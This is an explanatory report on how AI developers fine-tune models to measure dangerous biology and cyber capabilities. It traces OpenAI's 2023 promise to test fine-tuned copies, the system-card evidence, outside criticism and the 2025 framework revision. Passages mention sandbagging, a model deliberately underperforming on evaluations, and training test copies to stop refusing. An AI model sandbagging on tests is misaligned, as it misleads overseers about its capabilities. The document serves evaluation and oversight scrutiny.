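# What AI developers disclose about fine-tuning models to test for dangerous capabilities, and how outsiders have judged it

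## What elicitation fine-tuning is, and what an outsider must know to judge it

Elicitation fine-tuning is further training that an evaluator gives an AI model to measure how capable it can become in a dangerous domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Before releasing a model, some developers train a copy to be as dangerous as they can make it, test the copy and publish the scores. If the copy stays below a danger threshold, they may argue that nobody outside the company could push the model past that threshold either. The strength of this argument depends on how good the developer's attempt was, which most outsiders can judge only from the developer's published account.

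The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build a general-purpose model. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then refines the model. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a model that already works. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network.

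The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects examples of good performance, such as correct answers to questions about laboratory protocols, and training adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The choice of method affects what a run can uncover. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account in which supervised training strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning strengthens any strategy that earns the reward. The results of a supervised run therefore depend heavily on who wrote the examples.

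Fine-tuning is one form of elicitation, which is any effort to get a model to perform as well as it can on a test. Evaluators also write better prompts, allow repeated attempts, provide tools such as a web browser, and add "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan and act over many steps.

Evaluators use proxy tasks because, as *Safety Cases* (2024) points out, it would be dangerous to test directly whether a model can develop a bioweapon. In biology, these tasks may be questions about why a virology experiment failed. In cybersecurity, they are often "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on the practices of AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes human expert performance as a natural threshold: if a novice using the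 model falls well short of expert level on a key task, developers can take that as evidence that an obstacle to serious harm remains. Developers publish such results in a system card (also called a model card or model report), the report on testing and safety that accompanies a model.

A released model is a poor subject for these tests because its developer has usually trained it to decline harmful requests. A low score may then reflect refusals, which an adversary can often get around with a cleverly worded prompt or a little fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum therefore considers it good practice to keep copies with reduced safety restrictions for assessment only, and possibly to train them further in the capabilities of concern. Training a model to stop refusing is called anti-refusal training, and it produces a helpful-only model. Further training in biology or hacking then aims to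 improve the model's abilities in those fields. Both steps matter most for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and train them further, and its developer cannot undo the release if someone later finds a better way to train it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that active elicitation helps to check that nobody has adjusted the model to fail the tests despite having the underlying abilities.

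### The upper-bound claim as an inference

A developer can easily show that a model has a dangerous capability by demonstrating it once. The upper-bound claim is instead that no realistic outside actor could make the model score higher than the developer's fine-tuned copy did, or at least that none could make it score above a danger threshold.

Let S be the score of the developer's copy and T the threshold. Let B stand for the resources of the strongest adversary the developer has in mind, including money, chips, data and skill, and let M(B) be the highest score that anyone with those resources could get out of the model. The developer wants to show that M(B) is below T. What it has measured is S, the result of particular training runs, and S shows only that the model can reach at least that score. It is a lower bound on the model's capability. Now call the difference between the two g, so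 that M(B) = S + g. The claim is true exactly when

g < T − S.

A reader can work out the margin between the score and the threshold from the system card. If the fine-tuned copy scored 52% and the threshold is 60%, the margin is eight points. But the reader can't learn from any test score how far a capable adversary would beat the developer's result.

The developer has to argue that g is small. It can do so if its own run was at least as strong as any run within B, with data, methods and computing power to match. If this were true of every possible run, g could not exceed zero. Because nobody can try every run, the developer also needs grounds to believe that more effort would have added little, so that an adversary who did one thing better would gain a point or two rather than twenty.

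*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can never show that a tester has drawn out a model's full capability. It says that there are no principled methods for checking this, and that more training or better tools may always turn a failure into a success. One of its examples of weak elicitation is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software vulnerability. *Safety Cases* is less absolute, but it acknowledges that arguments from inability depend on fine-tuning reliably bringing capabilities out, and that researchers do not yet understand well when it does.

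The upper-bound claim concerns only misuse by people with limited means. This objection would defeat a broader claim about what the model could do under the best training anyone will ever devise, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* itself grants that for misuse, evaluators need consider only what humans can elicit.

### Whose effort the developer has to match

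*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls this narrower task human-bounding elicitation. The aim is to put an upper bound on how far a human adversary might get by modifying a model or interacting with it. The developer appoints a red team, a group that plays the part of the real adversaries. If the team is at least as capable as those adversaries, its best result is an upper bound on what they could achieve.

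Whether the team is good enough is then a fairly ordinary question about labour and skills. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and individually more skilled than the terrorists. They cannot match the worldwide community of people who publish new training methods, but this need not matter if the developer can repeat the test, because the contractors can read the same publications as the terrorists.

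A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can rerun the evaluation next year and respond to what it finds, but releasing the weights removes that safeguard. Elicitation methods may improve a great deal after release, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer can reproduce what the entire machine-learning research community could do. For an open-weight model, the original margin T − S has to be large enough to cover those later improvements. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly advises evaluators to leave room for better techniques, or to treat a result as valid only for a limited time.

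The comparison also requires the developer to say who the adversary is. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an example argument that an AI system cannot provide dangerous help with cyberattacks, accepts that limited elicitation may suffice when attackers are unsophisticated, but calls for the best known methods when they are sophisticated. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports the fullest published case of elicitation fine-tuning, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, assumes an adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Outsiders can compare such a figure with the developer's own spending, if the developer reports that too.

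### Data, compute and the stopping rule

Three facts about a run do most of the work in judging the size of g.

An outsider first needs to know how many examples the developer trained on, how good they were and how closely they resembled the test, because training improves only the skills it exercises. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming, but the gains still did not extend to every kind of task. So a developer that trains a model on general biology questions and then tests it on debugging laboratory protocols may see little gain, and the dataset may be the cause. A low score after training on tasks much like the test is far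 stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. The quality of an evaluator's data is also limited. *Safety case template for frontier AI* notes that a nation state may hold private material, such as an unpublished database of software vulnerabilities, that no evaluator can obtain.

Compute means the amount of calculation that went into the run. Developers can report it as training steps or as GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for an hour. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores grow with compute in reinforcement learning. They found that an S-shaped curve fits well:

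R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^k)

Here R(C) is the score after compute C, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling depends on the recipe, which is the combination of algorithm and settings, and the recipe that scores best with little compute may not score best with more. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues changed only the numerical precision of the calculations in the model's final layer, and the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer that runs one recipe to its limit learns only that recipe's ceiling, so its report should give the number of runs tried as well as the size of the largest. Developers do not always plan to give such figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety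 policy 75% for the justification of its elicitation methods and noted that the policy could add specifics such as the compute used for fine-tuning.

The stopping rule is the criterion a developer uses to decide when to end a run. Knowing it helps an outsider judge whether more effort would have added much. For example, suppose the danger threshold on some test is 60%, and two developers each fine-tune a model for 8,000 GPU-hours, recording the score along the way.

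| GPU-hours spent | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 34% |
| 2,000 | 51% | 40% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 46% |
| 8,000 (end of run) | 52% | 52% |

Both runs finish at 52%, eight points below the threshold. Run A had plateaued, gaining one point from its second-to-last doubling of compute and nothing from its last. Run B gained six points with every doubling and was still improving when its developer stopped. If that trend continued, Run B would reach 58% at 16,000 GPU-hours and cross the threshold at about 20,000. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, Run B's developer spent $20,000, and an adversary with $50,000 could pass 60%. If a system card gives only the final score, readers can't distinguish the two runs, and adding the compute figure wouldn't help because it is the same for both. They need the curve of score against compute, or at least a statement of why training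 ended.

Some doubt remains even with the curve. Run B might have levelled off just after its developer stopped, and Run A's plateau might be the ceiling of a poor training recipe. A gain as large as the one Khatri and colleagues got from their precision fix would lift Run A from 52% to 61%. A plateau can also be hard to recognise in advance. Cheng and colleagues fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of their Qwen runs, one that bends towards a ceiling and one that rises without limit. Both fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. The formulas separated only when the researchers extended training to 350 steps, almost doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone kept rising, while the run that included programming flattened. They add that the plateau typically appears late, after most runs with limited compute would have ended. A developer that stops early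 may therefore have no plateau to report.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* asks evaluators to keep refining prompts, training and tools until they see no more failures with easily fixable causes and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when no known approach would predictably yield a large improvement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is more doubtful that anyone can define a stopping point, since there will always be some way to improve a score, and it leaves open how much elicitation is enough. That uncertainty is a reason for developers to publish their stopping rule, because stopping when the budget ran out supports a very different estimate of g than stopping when a doubling of compute added less than one point.

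Two further details can make the comparison misleading. One is the starting checkpoint, the saved version of the model from which fine-tuning began. If the developer tested an early version and then kept improving the model, S describes a weaker model than the one the public received. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers assess the release version or one very similar to it, and warns that methods for estimating the difference between checkpoints are not yet reliable. The other is the set of tools and attempts the model had at test time. A model with internet access performs differently from one without it, and an adversary can try many times. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, training often raised the score for a single attempt and lowered it for 1,024 attempts, so a fine-tuned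 copy that looks stronger on one attempt may be weaker when an adversary makes many.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

### Stating the assumption and defending it

Every upper-bound claim depends on the assumption that elicitation was adequate, even if the developer doesn't state it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that regulation should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, give reasons for each, and submit those reasons to outside experts. The assumptions they list include that elicitation was adequate, that the evaluators considered all relevant threats, and that the proxy tasks are valid, meaning that a model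 that fails the proxy could not succeed at the real task. If a developer cannot justify its assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart would still have it run the tests, but would not let it cite them as evidence of safety, and would have regulation halt development.

They think the elicitation assumption may be defensible for misuse, because evaluators can fine-tune a version without safety training while the public reaches the model only through a monitored service. They see no way at present to defend it for AI systems that might cause harm on their own initiative. The argument about access does not apply to open-weight models, because an adversary can fine-tune those too. The developer's remaining advantage then lies in its data, compute and skill, so an outsider would need to see these reported.

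Outside review matters because people who test their own work tend to find it sound. In the related field of defences against harmful fine-tuning, *TamperBench* (2026) repeats an observation that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while other researchers who red-team such defences find that the best withstand several hundred. *Safety case template for frontier AI* asks developers to document the whole elicitation process and give the record, along with transcripts of individual runs, to independent reviewers. In this kind of methodology review, the reviewers examine how the developer ran its tests and need not run any themselves.

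Some of the record may be unsafe to publish. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for material that could alert malicious actors to new threats, and a dataset built to teach a model about pathogens would presumably qualify. An outside body can instead inspect such details and publish an attestation, a statement that it has seen them. The exception does not cover the number of examples, the GPU-hours or the reason for stopping, because these would give an adversary little help in rebuilding the dataset.

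## December 2023 to April 2025: a commitment to test fine-tuned models, and the dispute over whether it was kept

In December 2023 OpenAI promised to test copies of its models that it had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Its system cards for GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and deep research, published between August 2024 and February 2025, contain scores for one copy that may fit that description. That copy was based on GPT-4o, which newer models had already overtaken, and OpenAI did not report how it trained the copy. In spring 2025 a former employee and the *Financial Times* questioned whether the company was keeping its promise. That April OpenAI narrowed the promise to models whose weights it planned to release.

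### The promise in the first Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sets out how the company planned to track and limit catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and autonomy. A model rated medium for CBRN could help experts create a known threat. A model rated high could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field do so, or help an expert develop a new threat. OpenAI committed to deploy only models that rated medium or below with their safeguards in place, and to continue developing only those that rated high or below.

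OpenAI would give each model a "pre-mitigation" rating, which ignores safeguards, and a "post-mitigation" rating, which includes them. The promise about fine-tuning concerns the pre-mitigation rating, which OpenAI wanted to describe the "worst known case", meaning a model tailored to the domain in question. It would test base models with well-chosen prompts and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". A misuse vector is a way someone could use the model to do harm. OpenAI reasoned that fine-tuning and other domain-specific improvements might bring out more of a model's capabilities. It planned to run these tests before, during and after training, and also after any major algorithmic breakthrough or whenever effective compute (the amount of calculation, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled.

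The promise has two parts. Testing a helpful-only model satisfies the first, "without any mitigations". The second, a copy "designed for the particular misuse vector", requires more, such as further training in virology or in breaking into software. Much of the later dispute is about this difference, because OpenAI regularly tested models without refusal training but published very little about copies trained in a dangerous field.

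The framework does not specify how much data or compute such a run should use or when it should stop. OpenAI also did not promise to publish the results for each fine-tuned version. Outsiders could therefore see that the company had made a commitment, but they had no agreed way to tell whether it had met it.

Audits might have filled the gap, since OpenAI promised in the same document that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methodology. A methodology review could have covered the dataset, the compute and the stopping rule without making any of them public. But OpenAI left the timing to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews evaluation results, and to requests from its leadership or board.

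### What other developers had promised by the end of 2024

Anthropic came closest to OpenAI's commitment. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised to test models without safety training such as harmlessness training, on the assumption that attackers might steal the weights or get around the safeguards. It also promised to consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, it would do basic fine-tuning to help models follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. This removes obstacles to a good score but does not teach the model any biology or hacking. Promising to consider the effect of further fine-tuning is also a weaker commitment than promising to do it.

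Google DeepMind's commitment, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, was mainly about timing. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Redwood Research raised the problem that elicitation methods improve after a model's release. Regular retesting helps with this, but it does not settle whether the evaluators will train a specialised copy of the model for each danger.

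Meta had the most to gain from such tests, because its Llama models were open-weight. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July 2024, reported "uplift" trials, in which volunteers worked with and without the model on tasks related to cyberattacks or to chemical and biological weapons. These trials cannot show how much more the model would help after someone had trained it on specialist data.

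### One fine-tuned model in five system cards

OpenAI's first system card in this period was the *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024). OpenAI reported that it had tried several ways to bring out the model's capabilities, "including custom training where relevant", but did not say which categories it had considered relevant.

The clearest example in that card is a biology experiment. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version of GPT-4o specially trained to answer dangerous questions directly. OpenAI gave no dataset size, compute or stopping rule for this anti-refusal training, and it did not describe any training meant to make the model better at biology.

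In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each of 172 capture-the-flag tasks, with standard hacking tools and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. The model solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college tasks and 1% of the professional ones. Some of its failures had little to do with hacking ability. For example, it sometimes printed files so large that they filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Training or better scaffolding might fix a fault like that. OpenAI rated the model low in cybersecurity and biology, and borderline medium in persuasion.

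A month later, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (September 2024) gave a fine-tuned model its own published score. The card covers o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One of its biology tests measured whether a model could do the computer work of a laboratory assistant, and the results included a row for "Fine-tuned GPT-4o". That row appeared again in the December 2024 card for the full o1 model and in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published on 31 January 2025.

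The test has three tasks. One involves AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In another, the model must find the published genome of a strain of the Ebola virus and report its first 60 letters. In the third, it must order DNA from Twist, a company that makes it. Some models worked through a browser tool built by Ranger, a software-testing company. These are some of the results in the o3-mini card:

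| Model tested | AlphaFold | Ebola sequence | DNA order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with Ranger's browser | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Ranger's browser | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| o1-preview, released version | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview, pre-mitigation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o1, pre-mitigation | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| o3-mini, pre-mitigation | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, pre-mitigation, with Ranger's browser | 0% | 92% | 92% |

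OpenAI said that the fine-tuned GPT-4o could occasionally complete a task but often got derailed. It did not report what examples it had trained the model on, how many it had used, how much compute the training had taken or why it had stopped training. Readers cannot tell whether the training concerned biology or only the general use of software.

The scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI labelled them both as pass@10 and as a success rate over ten attempts, which are different measures. If a model attempts a single task ten times, pass@10 can only be 0% or 100%, because the model either succeeds at least once or never does. A score of 10% must therefore be the share of attempts that succeeded. If OpenAI ran ten attempts, the fine-tuned model succeeded once. Other scores, such as 83% and 92%, cannot come from ten attempts, but 10 and 11 successes out of 12 would produce them.

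One success in ten is weak evidence about a model's ability. By a standard calculation, the true success rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. Even with no successes in ten, it could be as high as about 30%. These ranges reflect only chance variation in this model's results, not g, the further improvement that an adversary with better training data might achieve.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either. The closest comparison is between the fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o with Ranger's browser, but the fine-tuned model isn't listed with that browser. The fine-tuned model succeeded on the AlphaFold task once in ten attempts and the browser version never did, while the browser version did better on the DNA order. To know what the training changed, a reader would need the original GPT-4o's scores with the same tools as the fine-tuned model.

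The fine-tuned GPT-4o row is almost useless as an upper bound for the newer models. The fine-tuned GPT-4o never found the Ebola sequence, while the released o1-preview found it every time without any reported special training. To learn how well o1 or o3-mini could do with task-specific training, OpenAI would have had to train those models, and neither model's card includes a row for a fine-tuned version on this test.

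### What the tests without refusal training could show

The cards did include models that OpenAI kept for research and labelled "pre-mitigation". In the o3-mini card, OpenAI said it had trained these models to be helpful even when a request would lead to an unsafe answer. This makes them helpful-only models, so testing them meets the part of the 2023 promise about removing mitigations.

The pre-mitigation models, which had no refusal training and were meant to represent the worst case, sometimes did worse than the released versions. The pre-mitigation o1-preview failed the Ebola task every time, while the released version never failed it. On 108 open-ended questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, the pre-mitigation o3-mini scored 18% and the released model 23%. If refusals were the only difference, the pre-mitigation models should have done at least as well, but the two versions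 also went through different training. On these tests, the pre-mitigation score was therefore not an upper bound even on the model that OpenAI was about to release.

The choice of checkpoint introduced a similar error. In the September 2024 card, OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1-preview and noted where the final version did better. With 12 attempts per task, the near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school hacking tasks and 2.5% of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Ordinary improvements late in development had added about 16 points on the high-school tasks. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both sets of results, since few readers could otherwise have guessed that the difference was this large.

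OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024) raised the issue again. It reported that the full o1 model performed comparably to o1-preview or worse on hacking tasks, scoring 13% at college level against o1-preview's 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, and described the o1 it tested as near-final. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. Roon wrote that the company had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous rather than to show off their abilities. Mowshowitz concluded that the card described a model substantially worse than the one the public received.

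Outside testers also found signs of incomplete elicitation. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had access to o1-preview from 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September. OpenAI reported that METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the models' capabilities in that time. A small amount of work on the scaffolding had already raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR believed that more computing power at test time or small amounts of fine-tuning would bring out more capability.

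METR reached much the same conclusion about an early version of o1 in the December card. The model performed about as well as people given two hours per task, but METR did not consider this a good upper bound. It estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool-use formats the model had seen in training. That information would have helped METR remove some of those failures, and withholding it is harder to justify than withholding a dataset about pathogens.

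### A lower bound used to support a risk rating

OpenAI added a passage to the December card on how to read its results. It said it aimed to test the worst known case, using custom post-training, scaffolding and prompting, but that readers should treat its evaluations as a lower bound because more prompting or fine-tuning "could" reveal behaviour that the tests had missed. In the o3-mini card of January 2025, OpenAI strengthened the warning, saying that further fine-tuning and similar measures were "likely" to reveal such behaviour.

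The warning is accurate, but it is in tension with how OpenAI used the scores, because the Safety Advisory Group had to decide whether a model fell below a risk threshold. OpenAI could have argued that the improvement its tests missed was small, or that monitoring would catch users who found it. The card instead describes gradual deployment and monitoring as ways to learn more about the models.

Two results in the o3-mini card suggest that the missing improvement was sometimes large. On a set of real software problems, OpenAI measured 39% with one publicly available scaffold and 61% with its own tools, although the second figure came from a slightly different checkpoint. The model scored 0% on another test, which asked it to reproduce changes that OpenAI's engineers had made to the company's code. OpenAI suspected that the model was following instructions poorly and was confused about the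 format for calling tools. The model kept trying to use a tool that did not exist, even after repeated correction. Fine-tuning on the correct format was an obvious next step, but OpenAI did not report trying it. These results show that a low score can reflect the test set-up more than the model's ability, but both tests belong to the autonomy category, so they do not show that biology scores were equally incomplete.

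OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, dropped model training from its main list of elicitation methods. Deep research searches the web over many steps and writes reports, using an early version of the o3 model. The o1 and o3-mini cards had listed "custom model training, scaffolding, and prompting where relevant", but the corresponding sentence for deep research lists only custom scaffolding and prompting. A later passage still includes custom post-training among the techniques that OpenAI uses to test the worst known case. The pre-mitigation model, which had its own post-training, might account for that, but OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy.

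The omission mattered more than it would have a year earlier. OpenAI wrote that, according to several biology tests, its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, which was its high threshold, and that it expected models to cross it soon. Deep research scored 27% or 28% on the open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, depending on whether it could browse the web, while the median among 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%. It already outperformed the average human on some other biology tests. When a model is this close to the threshold, even a modest gain from specialised training could change its rating, and OpenAI's list of elicitation methods does not suggest that it had measured that gain.

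### Steven Adler's challenge

Steven Adler previously led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, according to Lawfare's contributor page. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), he argued that the industry was testing the wrong models. A developer can train a task-specific version of a model to show how capable it can become at one dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon. A developer that tests only the general version will underestimate the risk.

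Adler praised OpenAI for making the strongest commitment of any company, because it alone had promised to evaluate task-specific versions of its models to understand the worst case. But after reviewing the public reports, he could not tell whether OpenAI was following through. He thought all the leading companies should do this testing, and that those unwilling or unable to do it yet could adopt intermediate measures.

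The system cards support this claim about the public evidence. The same scores for the fine-tuned GPT-4o appeared in September, December and January, while OpenAI kept adding rows to the table for its newer models. If it had fine-tuned o1 or o3-mini for the same test, that table would have been the natural place to report the results. The phrase "where relevant" leaves unclear how much unpublished work OpenAI did, if any.

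The absence of test results from a system card is weaker evidence about what OpenAI did internally. OpenAI had not promised in the framework to publish every result, and it might have had security reasons for leaving some out. It could still have answered Adler's question, without revealing any training examples, by confirming that it had run the tests or asking an outside body to attest to them.

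One reader of Adler's post pointed out a more basic difficulty: the most capable version of a model does not yet exist on the day of its release, because other people later build better scaffolds and train it for new tasks. A reply largely accepted this, but added that companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and do not seem to test those either. Starting with those versions would be cheap, since the developer has already paid for the training.

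Another commenter had been on a team that helped start work on dangerous-capability evaluations in 2022. He recalled warning that the effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. His colleagues agreed, and said they would use weaker methods for the time being. Almost three years later, he was surprised and sad to find that task-specific fine-tuning was still not normal practice. His worry makes sense for tests that developers use to justify a release, because a weak test can falsely reassure people who would otherwise know that the risk was uncertain.

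### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's answer

The dispute reached a wider audience on 11 April 2025, when the *Financial Times* published "OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time". According to people familiar with the work, staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, down from months. A shorter schedule makes elicitation fine-tuning especially difficult because evaluators have to assemble specialist data, train a copy of the model, test it and often try again with a different recipe.

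The newspaper also reported on OpenAI's 2023 promise to test fine-tuned models. It said OpenAI had fine-tuned models for misuse testing only in a limited way, and had chosen an older and less capable model. Its evidence included the o3-mini system card, which covered a fine-tuned GPT-4o. OpenAI had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after similar training. People close to such tests said they are expensive because they require outside experts, special datasets, engineers' time and computing power. Adler told the newspaper that if OpenAI was not keeping its commitment, the public deserved to know.

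OpenAI replied that its schedules were shorter because it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. On fine-tuning, it said there was no agreed method for this kind of testing, but it was confident that its methods were the best available and that its reports made them transparent. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

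Because there is indeed no standard recipe, it is more important for a developer to describe the one it used, and OpenAI had not done so for its fine-tuned GPT-4o. If every company followed the same procedure, a system card could refer to it.

The reply also left the main factual question open, because OpenAI neither named a newer model that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse nor publicly claimed that its helpful-only models fulfilled the promise. The words "without any mitigations in place" would have given that claim some support, but it would have been hard to reconcile with "designed for the particular misuse vector".

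### Version 2 of the framework

Four days later, on 15 April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. According to its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would now handle persuasion through other policies rather than the framework. It also created research categories for risks that did not yet qualify for full tracking, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms.

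In the new text on elicitation, OpenAI said it would try to approximate the full capability that the attackers in its threat model could extract from the version it planned to deploy. It would use the strongest available system settings, the best existing scaffolds and a copy of the model that almost never refused its test questions. It would adjust these measures to the access it expected attackers to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if it planned to release the weights.

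| | Version 1, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the test | The worst case known to OpenAI | What the adversaries in its threat model could extract |
| Refusals | Test copies without mitigations | Test copies that almost never refuse |
| Training for a particular misuse | Promised for pre-mitigation tests in general | Given as an example for models with released weights |

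Version 2 therefore kept the helpful-only model but dropped the general promise to fine-tune models for specific tasks. OpenAI would no longer need to train a copy in virology or hacking for a model that it served only from its own computers. The narrower rule still covered open-weight models, for which the upper-bound claim is hardest to defend.

Adler objected on X that OpenAI was quietly reducing its safety commitments. The company had published a list of the changes between the two versions, but the list omitted the end of the requirement to test fine-tuned models, a promise under dispute that same week. This complaint is partly about openness and does not depend on whether the new rule is wise.

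OpenAI's text implies a reason for the change, though the company did not present it as one. An attacker who can reach a model only through a monitored service cannot alter its weights, so a test with altered weights overstates what that attacker can do. In terms of the upper-bound claim, B no longer includes the ability to train the model, so M(B) falls. Version 2 is clearer on this point than the first framework, which called for the worst known case without specifying who might bring it about.

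The reasoning depends on attackers not having the weights. In the first framework, OpenAI used pre-mitigation risk to decide how strongly to protect a model against theft. A thief could fine-tune the stolen weights, so a test on a fine-tuned copy would show how damaging the theft would be. OpenAI also sells fine-tuning for some of its models, including GPT-4o since August 2024. Customers do not receive the weights, and OpenAI can screen their data, but they can change the model's behaviour in ways that prompting cannot. For both thieves and malicious customers, testing a helpful-only model with good scaffolding may underestimate M(B).

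The stronger argument for the narrower rule is cost, since a company that releases many models cannot easily repeat a serious fine-tuning run for each one in every dangerous field. But OpenAI could have fine-tuned one model per generation and published how much the training added to its capabilities. Readers could then have applied that estimate, with some caution, to similar models. Version 2 does not require even this for models that stay on OpenAI's servers.

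AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), thought the new framework was clearly better organised than the old one and more coherent about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. But it found the framework underspecified and not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) goes further, finding that the framework requests evaluations for a minority of risks and demands them for none. On its reading, the chief executive can decide whether evaluations take place, who carries them out and what resources they get. The framework asks the board's safety committee to hold the chief executive to account but does not require it to. If this is right, even the surviving commitment to fine-tune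 open-weight models depends on OpenAI's willingness to honour it. The history of the framework's first version gives some support to that view, since outsiders could not establish whether OpenAI had kept its commitment.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) was the first published under version 2 of the company's framework, and outside reviewers graded it later that year. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Version 2 did not call for a copy fine-tuned for misuse, because both models were available only through OpenAI's own services. OpenAI released its first open-weight model under version 2, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

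## June to October 2025: outside reviewers grade the main developers' system cards

Between June and October 2025, outside reviewers examined the system cards OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published that spring. They found that the companies disclosed little about elicitation, and that some of the elicitation visible to reviewers was weak enough to cut a score by more than half. Several of the reviewers also helped write STREAM, a reporting standard that sets out what developers should disclose about their tests. To meet it in full, a developer that fine-tuned a model must say so and describe the data or the methods, but need not report the number of examples, the training compute or the stopping rule.

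### One model, two very different scores

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed what the three companies had published by June 2025. Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch website, concluded that the companies were underestimating their models and that outsiders could not tell by how much. The companies kept most of their elicitation hidden, which made a systematic review impossible, so the post gives a few hand-picked examples of poor elicitation. These suggest how large the problem could be but cannot establish how common it was.

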